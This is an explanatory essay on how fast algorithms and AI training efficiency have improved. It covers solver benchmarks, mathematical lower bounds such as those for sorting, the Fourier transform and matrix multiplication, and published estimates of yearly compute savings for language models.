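One of their algorithm families finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first algorithm, from 1977, took n³ steps. Versions that took n² and n log n steps followed within two years, and one that took n steps came in 1982. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain in five years. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any program has to read all n numbers. The gain averages 93% a year over the period from 1977 to 2019, but all of it came in the first five years.

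The table gives the results for 110 families. The hardware comparison is a standard test of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

| Size of input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only when the input had about a trillion items. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

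The algorithm families that improved fastest typically began with an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially with the input. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares such problems to guessing the combination of a lock, where each extra dial multiplies the work. For example, the obvious way to find the best arrangement of a search tree, a structure for looking up data, takes exponentially many steps. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ steps for n items, and later that year Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n, which is still the best exact method. For a large tree, these algorithms gave a greater speedup than any plausible improvement in chips could have.

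Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth improvement of hardware. An algorithm family that has improved only once or twice doesn't really have a growth curve, so its yearly rate is an average and not evidence of exponential growth. In the 1970s, researchers started 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, but both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that progress slowed because some algorithms had already reached their mathematical limits, the easier discoveries came first, or researchers had turned to approximate methods.

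Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 1,000n steps counts the same as one that takes 2n. However, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 65% of the families and found almost the same gains. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because the constants in its theoretically fastest methods are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. A more serious limitation is that they excluded approximate answers, the use of several processors and anything that helps only on typical inputs. Much of the progress in practical software comes from these methods.

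### Six areas of practical software

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at programs that people actually ran. One of the six areas was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Another area included integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers.

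| Area | Typical progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% a year in competitions | nearly all, as the hardware barely changed |
| Chess and Go | 50 Elo points a year in chess, one rank a year in Go | about half |
| Factoring whole numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | exponential gains in effective speed | about half |
| Integer programming | speed doubled every year | all, as the hardware was fixed |
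| Machine learning | ever smaller gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in these areas. But she warned that she had heard of some of the examples because progress had been fast, and the physics figures came from a report arguing for more spending on simulations. In SAT, the choice of examples can greatly change the measured progress. In one collection that a researcher compiled to illustrate fast progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Gains were far slower in the competitions, whose organisers chose the problems without knowing how much solvers would improve on them.

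Grace also found that progress was fairly smooth from year to year, which seems to contradict Sherry and Thompson. Progress probably looked smooth because practical programs combine many small techniques and testers average results over hundreds of problems. Single programs can still make large jumps. In one chess rating list that kept hardware equal, nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came from one program, Rybka, in 2008.

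### Twenty years of SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, directly compared the effects of software and hardware progress. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems that at least one solver in each group solved.

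| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer tied with old software on the new one. Individually, the new solvers did slightly better, solving an average of 94 problems against 80. So two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, at least on this set of problems.

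The result depends on which solvers count as old. In the late 1990s, SAT solvers began to learn from contradictions. When a solver reaches one, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination. All three old solvers already did this. Satz, a 1998 solver built on the earlier design, solved only nine problems even on the 2019 computer. If the old solvers had all been like Satz, the comparison would have clearly favored software.

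The effects of hardware and software were also hard to separate. The newer computer raised the score of Grasp, the oldest solver, only from 73 to 76, but it raised the score of MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, from 77 to 195. Fichte and his co-authors suspected that the newest solvers were tuned to modern machines. If so, part of the apparent improvement in software depends on newer hardware.

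### The claim of a 43,000-fold gain

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress comes from linear programming, which finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when every cost and limit is a simple sum. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave an example it credited to the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

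The claim is based on a measurement in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015). Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, ran three versions of CPLEX on one computer with a 2 GHz processor, using a problem with about 1.6 million variables and 400,000 constraints.

| Version of CPLEX | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
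| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The 43,000 was therefore measured on fixed hardware. The 82 years seems to be a calculation, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is 82 years. The speed-up amounts to a doubling every year, and the rate was about the same before and after 1997. But this is one problem at three dates, and Grace thought that people had very likely chosen it because the speed-up was so large. She also cites an earlier talk in which Bixby reported speed-ups of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines for a whole class of linear programs. On those figures, the speed-up from algorithms was about twice that from hardware, compared with 43 times in the famous example.

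The example shows that an old method can become vastly faster. Bixby notes that the algorithm was the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The gain came from carrying out that method more cleverly, and Sherry and Thompson's measure would miss such a gain. But the example can't support the council's broader statement that algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processors "in many areas". Sherry and Thompson set out to test that statement because it rested on linear solvers alone.

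### Integer programming

Integer programs have a longer and broader record of such comparisons. A solver first solves the problem without requiring quantities to be whole numbers. If the best plan uses 3.5 lorries, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with at most three lorries and one with at least four, and repeats this for every fraction that remains. The number of cases can grow very quickly. Better solvers simplify the problem first and add constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out fractional plans without losing any whole-number ones.

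Bixby tested successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 real problems and multiplied together the gains from each version to the next. The combined speedup from 1991 to 2007 was 29,530-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Six more years of gains in Gurobi brought the speedup to over 1.1 million-fold by 2015. The gain from a single version of Gurobi varied from 1.3-fold to 2.4-fold, but the combined speedup averaged 1.8-fold a year over 24 years. This record looks more like a long exponential than any other record of conventional software.

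It also comes from a company that sells solvers. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that Gurobi's chief executive had designed and analysed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. Solver companies compete hard over such numbers. In 2018 Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX, based on 99 problems from a set of 240, and later apologised. Mittelmann (2019), who ran the benchmark that Gurobi cited, describes the episode in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*.

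The method of calculation matters even more than the incentive. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites another study of the same two versions of CPLEX, from 1991 and 2007, which found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. That study compared the two versions directly, but the old one solved only 15% of the problems before the time limit. A program that is stopped after eight hours counts as taking eight hours, even if it would have needed a century, so the 68-fold figure is far too low. Multiplying the gains of successive versions mostly avoids this problem, but a small bias in each step would also multiply. The true average lies somewhere in a very wide range, and it may not mean much for problems that the old version would never have finished.

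In their own test, Koch and his co-authors took each problem and compared the best solver from around 2001 with the best from 2020. They estimated the gain from hardware separately.

| Source of gain, 2001–2020 | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20× | 16% |
| Algorithms for linear programs | 9× | 12% |
| Algorithms for integer programs | 50× | 22% |

These rates are much lower than Bixby's, partly because they leave out the problems that only new solvers can handle, which made up 149 of the 240 in one standard set. Koch and colleagues say they could have produced any speed-up they liked by adding more such problems and allowing more time. Other biases raise the measured rates. Developers tune new solvers to the public test problems, and the new solvers could use eight processor cores while most of the old ones could use only one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain needed newer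 chips. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain for integer programs since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and attributes it to decades of small improvements.

Koch and colleagues also describe how progress on a single problem usually goes. At first no solver can handle it. Then someone solves it, almost always because of a better algorithm. For some years both algorithms and hardware reduce the time it takes to solve, and once it is easy, only hardware does. Progress on one problem is therefore closer to an S-curve than to an exponential. The average across problems can still improve along a smooth exponential, as long as there are always harder problems at an earlier stage. Testers help sustain this trend by discarding problems that have become too easy.

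### Why algorithms kept pace with hardware

Robin Hanson's preferred explanation for why algorithms and hardware might improve at a similar rate was that better computers drive progress in algorithms by letting people try new ideas or use known ones. He found less support for two alternatives. Chip designers and programmers might both depend on better software tools, but tools don't feature prominently in accounts of the two fields. Better algorithms might also make better chips possible, but that wasn't what he had heard.

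From this, Hanson predicted in 2013 that algorithms that run one step at a time would improve more slowly, because single processors had stopped getting much faster. Computers that do many things in parallel were still improving, so he expected parallel algorithms to keep their pace until that hardware slowed as well. If he was right, a government that wants better algorithms should pay for better chips, and programs that improve themselves are less likely to make huge gains.

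Part of the similarity is probably a selection effect. The equal rates came largely from Grace's areas, and Sherry and Thompson's wider sample doesn't show them. For inputs of a million items, 70% of algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware, and a few improved far faster. The timing doesn't match for these algorithms either, because their rate of improvement fell after the 1970s while chips kept getting faster for decades. That isn't surprising, since theorists find most of these algorithms with pen and paper.

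Hanson's explanation fits solvers better, because developers improve them by trial and error on thousands of problems. There is also some support for the idea that people were waiting to use known methods. Ralph Gomory published a cutting-plane method in the 1950s, but commercial solvers made little use of such methods until 1998, when CPLEX adopted a backlog of them and improved by one of its largest margins. Solvers for the underlying linear programs had also just become much more reliable, so developers may not have been waiting for bigger computers. Either way, solvers can't get the same gain again from methods they already use.

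The records differ on whether progress in integer programming slowed after single-processor speeds stalled around 2005. Bixby's figures show little slowdown, with gains of 1.9-fold a year before 2007 and about 1.8-fold a year from 2009 to 2015. The direct comparisons that Koch and colleagues summarise show a sharp one, from 12-fold over the five years ending in 2002 to 4.7-fold over the next ten. But the earlier period includes the backlog of 1998, and time limits lower both figures.

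Linear programming fits the prediction best. Bixby reported little progress in its algorithms after 2004, about when clock speeds levelled off. In 2020, according to Koch and colleagues, no leading solver used graphics processors (GPUs), the highly parallel chips that also train AI models, because they seemed unsuited to problems in which most of the numbers are zero. Some now do, and in Mittelmann's latest tests, updated in March 2026, the best GPU solver took 21 seconds on an average problem, slightly less than the 25 seconds of the best solver on an ordinary processor. On a newer GPU the best time fell to 15 seconds. A method called PDLP took 421 seconds on the ordinary processor, but a version written for GPUs took 47, which made it competitive. At least in this field, then, progress in algorithms still depends on the hardware available to run them.

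## Mathematical limits on how fast an algorithm can be

Some algorithms stop improving because their task has a lower bound, a minimum number of steps that every algorithm of a given kind needs. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for certain tasks, and no hardware can change them.

Sorting has one of the simplest mathematical limits on speed. Suppose a program can learn about a list of names only by comparing two of them at a time. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons have at most 2^k possible combinations of outcomes. A list of n names can start in n! different orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the program has to rearrange each one differently. So 2^k must be at least n!, which means k must be at least log₂(n!). Three names have six possible orders, but two comparisons can distinguish only four, so no program can always sort three names with two comparisons.

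Any algorithm that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million, so a better algorithm could reduce the worst case by at most 2.4%.

But the bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program can sort whole numbers without comparing them, by placing them into piles according to one digit at a time. Sorting a million eight-digit numbers this way takes eight passes through the list, or 8 million placements.

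### Shannon's limit

Error-correcting codes show what happens to a field that reaches its limit. Noise on a radio link flips some of the bits, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver recover the original message. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which a code can send data with almost no errors. The proof didn't provide a practical code that reached this rate, and engineers spent the next half-century looking for one.

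The progress of error-correcting codes can be measured by the energy a sender needs for each bit of data. Without a code, keeping errors to one in 100,000 takes about nine times the minimum energy possible with a code that doubles the length of the message. Turbo codes, which Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented in 1993, needed only about 17% more than the minimum. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that came within 1% of it. Nobody can repeat the ninefold improvement, because less than 1% of the energy is left to save.

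The 2001 code belonged to a type that Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s, when computers were too slow to decode it. This illustrates Hanson's suggestion that people sometimes know a better algorithm long before their machines can use it. Wireless links kept getting faster after 2001 because Shannon's limit depends on the channel, and engineers raised the limit by adding antennas and using more of the radio spectrum.

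### Limits that nobody had proved

Proofs of this kind are rare. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, until November 2026 the best lower bounds for general circuits on problems such as checking a list for duplicates grew only in proportion to the length of the input. That is hardly more than the time needed to read the list. Where proofs were missing, researchers often treated the best known algorithm as the limit because so many people had failed to beat it.

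This has turned out to be a mistake twice in multiplication. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² steps for two n-digit numbers. According to Scientific American, people believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster one in 1960. To work out 12 × 34, the school method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba noticed that only the sum of the middle two matters, and that (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 1 × 3 − 2 × 4 gives that sum, 10, so three products are enough. Applying the trick repeatedly to long numbers cuts the work from n² to about n^1.585.

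In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in close to n log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was achievable and the best possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved it in 2019, which settled the first part of the conjecture, according to UNSW's *David Harvey* (2019). The second part, that no algorithm could be faster, turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is a very small positive number.

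Harvey (2026) wrote in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that people had widely believed n log n to be optimal. He contrasted the new bound with the other surprising results in the release: "most of them were at least supposed to be true. This one was not." The bound also has consequences for quantum computing, because Kayal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* how to turn a faster multiplication circuit into an equally improved circuit for a central step of quantum factoring.

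Other assumed limits were broken in the same month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the best known algorithms took about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on why people believed that nobody could reduce the exponent. Many researchers had tried and failed, which he acknowledged was not mathematical evidence. 3SUM and some 15 to 20 other problems were known to be equally hard, but that did not show that any of them was hard. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists an AI-generated algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992 and then, by 11 October, one with 1.962. For a list of a million numbers, the second exponent cuts the steps by about 40%, ignoring constant factors.

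More depended on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the steps needed to solve the hardest formulas in 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem, grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI disproved it on 26 October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive limits for many other tasks, and those limits are now open questions again. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* mentions computational biology and database management among the fields affected.

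### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of its n frequencies. Working out each frequency separately takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, shares intermediate sums between frequencies and takes about n log n steps. For n = 2³⁰, about a billion samples, that is 36 million times fewer steps.

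After such a gain, much less improvement was possible. OpenAI's October algorithm reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. Big O Speedrun records a reduction of 0.00102 by 11 October, and *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) raised it to 0.00302 in November. On 24 November, OpenAI gave a much faster algorithm and proved a lower bound of n√(log n), up to a constant factor. The table compares these results for 2³⁰ samples, where log₂ n is 30.

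| Result in 2026 | Power of log n | Gain over n log n, before constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 October | 1 − 10⁻¹³ | 1.0000000000003× |
| Record on 11 October | 0.99898 | 1.003× |
| Yao and Liu, November | 0.99698 | 1.01× |
| Lower bound, 24 November | 0.5 | 5.5× |

In five days, the saving in the exponent grew ten-billion-fold, but the number of steps fell by only about a third of one percent. A plot of the saving alone would make progress look explosive. Integer multiplication followed the same pattern, and its saving rose from about 10⁻⁵⁵ to 0.0016 within a week.

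The 5.5-fold figure is the square root of 30. Even for 2¹⁰⁰ samples, more than any computer could store, the gain would be only tenfold. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that OpenAI's new circuits can get arbitrarily close to the power of one-half, but that it is still unknown whether any circuit reaches it exactly. The unknown constants could make the real gain larger or smaller than 5.5-fold.

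The bound applies to linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two available values by fixed weights and adds the results. The proof treats the transform as a table of weights linking every input to every output. A circuit below the bound could produce only tables that split into two parts, one with few nonzero weights and one built from few independent combinations of the inputs. The Fourier table doesn't split this way. When many independent signals are processed together, the same minimum applies to the average per signal. The proof doesn't cover programs that need only an approximate answer or only the few strongest frequencies.

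### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models is matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply Strassen's method to larger matrices by cutting each into four blocks, treating each block as a single entry, and multiplying the blocks the same way.

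A table with 1,024 rows allows ten rounds of this, which cuts the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million), according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. In general, the work grows as n^2.807, because log₂ 7 is about 2.807. Researchers have since tried to find the smallest possible exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that it can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a program has to write them all.

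The dates and exponents below come mainly from Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). The last column applies each exponent to a table with 10,000 rows.

| Year | Exponent | Gain over the school method, before constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | 6× |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 313× |
| 2012 | 2.37286 | 323× |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 327× |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 328× |
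| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1,000× |

Between 1990 and August 2026, the theoretical gain rose by less than 5%. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the improvements since 1987 were small and extremely difficult to obtain. OpenAI's October result then tripled the gain in one step, so extrapolating from those 36 years would have wrongly suggested that the exponent was settling near 2.37.

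Many researchers had hoped that the exponent would reach 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted it to be two "because it's beautiful". Gasarch also judged by appearance, and thought 2.371177 was too ugly to be the final answer but 2.25 was pretty enough. He expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, which would make him suspect 2.25 was optimal. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he admits that a proof of optimality had never occurred to him.

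OpenAI proved on 24 November that the exponent can't be below 2.25. The proof uses the fact that one can check a list for duplicates by sorting it and comparing neighbours. An exponent below 2.25 would make it possible to compress many such sorting circuits into one, and repeating the compression would make the circuit smaller than the minimum needed to check a list. This rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September.

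OpenAI derived a minimum for tables of ordinary size too. Not counting additions, multiplying two tables with n rows takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For 1,024 rows, that is about 3 million. Strassen's method uses 95 times as many, and the school method about 360 times as many. Methods that need far fewer may therefore exist for the sizes people use, or the true minimum may be well above 3 million.

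None of this has made AI cheaper so far. Nobody had found a case where the new method was faster in practice, according to a summary of the October release quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. At first there was no explicit method to test, because OpenAI's October argument proved that one existed without constructing it. Pass (2026) supplied a construction at the end of the month in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

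Constant factors are the usual obstacle. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 steps, it would beat the school method only for tables with more than 100 million rows, or 10¹⁶ entries. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Harvey and van der Hoeven's 2019 multiplication method is an extreme case, with a threshold of 2^(1729¹²), which Henry (2025) describes as far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. Lemire (2019) objected that he couldn't learn from their paper how long his laptop would take to multiply two 1,024-byte numbers, or whether the new method would beat the software he already had.

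That is a fair objection to measuring software progress by exponents, but the theory is still useful because it is hard to tell in advance which methods will become practical. According to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), a standard software library for large numbers now relies heavily on Schönhage and Strassen's algorithm from 1971.

### Problems with no best algorithm

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest algorithm. By his speed-up theorem, for any degree of improvement, such as from 2^t steps to t, there is a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and so on forever.

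Blum constructed these problems for the purpose. He took a numbered list of all possible programs and chose the correct answers so that any program on the list that runs too fast gets at least one answer wrong. To work out the answers, a program has to keep checking what the programs on the list do, and those near the top take the most computation to check. But each of them affects only one answer. A faster program can therefore store the answers that the first hundred affect and start checking at number 101. A still faster one can start at number 1,001.

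This improvement would be endless and far faster than exponential, but nobody could count on achieving it, because no general procedure can turn each program into its faster replacement, and the replacement may be faster only on enormous inputs. No everyday problem is known to behave this way.

For many useful problems, however, a single method is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. Leonid Levin described it in 1973, and it works whenever a program can easily check a proposed answer. Factoring is such a problem, since multiplying the factors shows whether they are right. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they produce. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, the constant factor is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In this sense people have had an optimal factoring algorithm for half a century, and all later progress has only reduced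 the constant.

### Is there a minimum for AI training?

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. A proof needs an exact definition of the task, and there isn't one for being good at science or programming.

Predicting text is easier to define. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained over 400 language models in 2022 and fitted a formula to their errors:

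loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third. The 1.69, which researchers call the irreducible error, remains however large N and D become. At least some of it must be unavoidable, because several words could often come next and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, of which more parameters and data could remove at most 0.25.

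This floor is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the models that anyone trained. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69, which leaves about 0.16 to gain. More importantly, the floor limits errors, not compute. The formula does not rule out better software reaching a loss of 1.94 with a thousandth of the compute. A small remaining loss also doesn't mean that little ability is left to gain, because a few rare tokens, such as the result of a long calculation, may be the ones that matter.

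The human brain offers a rough comparison for the compute used to train AI models. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was probably enough to match what the brain does, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, a person's brain has used about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32, after roughly a billion seconds of life. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times as much. Given Carlsmith's range, the ratio could be anywhere from one-fifth to 2,000.

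Even an exact figure for the brain would only show that learning with that much compute is possible. Some other system might need far less, so the figure wouldn't be a lower bound. The comparison may also overstate how efficiently the brain learns, because the 10²⁴ FLOP excludes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain before the person was born.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate how far AI software is from its effective limits. They allowed for a further efficiency gain of between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold once AI can do all AI research. At threefold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices, the smaller gain would take about 13 years and the larger about 34. The range is wide because it depends on a judgement about how much better than the brain a learning system could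 be. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the limit isn't close, but it can't show that progress will stay exponential until then.

Any such limit also depends on how the task is defined. Sorting a million search results takes at least 18.49 million comparisons, but finding only the ten best takes little more than a million. Similarly, the minimum for matrix multiplication applies to exact products, which an AI model often doesn't need. Developers already use less precise numbers and skip most of a model's parameters for each token. No theorem gives the number of such substitutions that remain, or the amount of research needed to find the next one.

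## Estimates from released AI models

Researchers can use released AI models to estimate how quickly the compute needed for training has fallen in practice, though nobody knows the least that training could need. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its ability. Some researchers then track the least compute that reaches a fixed level of ability, while others fit an equation to all the models at once.

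### Tracking a fixed level of ability

To measure progress at a fixed level of performance, a researcher picks a test score and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model used to reach it. The researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly rate.

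*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a simple example comparing two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. On this comparison, the compute needed for that level of ability fell about 40-fold per year, because a tenfold reduction every 7.5 months compounds to 10^1.6 over 12 months.

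In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. But Erdil reports in *Algorithmic progress* that the rates measured at an easy level and a difficult one can differ by about a factor of ten.

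### Fitting an equation

Researchers can estimate progress by fitting an equation to the performance of all models, not just the record-setters. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022). They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement per year. Their 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez and Brown's figure. They attribute about 45% of the progress in image classification to better algorithms, about 45% to more compute, and the rest to more data.

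Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models. They started from DeepMind's formula for a model's loss and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D with effective amounts that also depend on the release date t, in years:

effective N = N · e^(at)

effective D = D · e^(bt)

The rates a and b describe how quickly better software reduces the parameters (N) and data (D) needed to reach a given loss. A model from 2020 therefore counts as larger than one from 2015 with the same number of parameters. The estimates of a and b are the values that best reproduce the losses of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is a + b. This sum was about 0.99 per year, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 (e^0.99)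 each year.

Compute needs therefore halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to a 1.8- to 6.3-fold reduction per year. People usually round the central estimate to threefold per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for Ho and Besiroglu's study to 1.5- to 64-fold.

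Language models often outgrow a test within a year or two, which makes long records hard to build. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. Models that took several of the same tests link the tests together. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that:

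ability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share software and differ mainly in how much compute went into them. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points.

Subtracting k · ln(compute) from a model's ability, with k = 0.168, leaves b, which rose by 0.297 points a year among the leading models. Without better software, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute to gain 0.297 points. A year of software progress was therefore equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute.

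A small change in k alters this result a lot. Estimating k from the Llama and Llama 2 families gave fivefold and fourfold progress, but Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold, and Ho and Denain's team could not explain why. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Estimating k from all the models at once gave only 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. A simple regression of ability on compute and date gave 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40.

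### Catching up with an existing level

Scher applied the fixed-level method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. The table shows four of the levels.

| Score | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
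| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6× |

The median across all levels was 16-fold. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted was 57-fold, which the title rounds to "60×". After also considering other research, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, which is how much the best models improve through software alone. The first company to reach a level shows others that it is possible, and they can use its model to produce training data for smaller ones. Nobody can observe progress at the frontier directly, because nobody trained an enormous model with the software of 2012 to compare with today's models.

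Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that Scher's result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and Shah accepted that the objection was wrong. He still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. For the following year, Scher expected the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

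### The range of current estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold per year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho stressed that the guess could easily change. One comparison in the review implies a lower rate of two- to fivefold per year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The review also lists an estimate of threefold per year, with an interval of 2 to 40, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who separated the effects of compute and software on the length of task that AI can complete.

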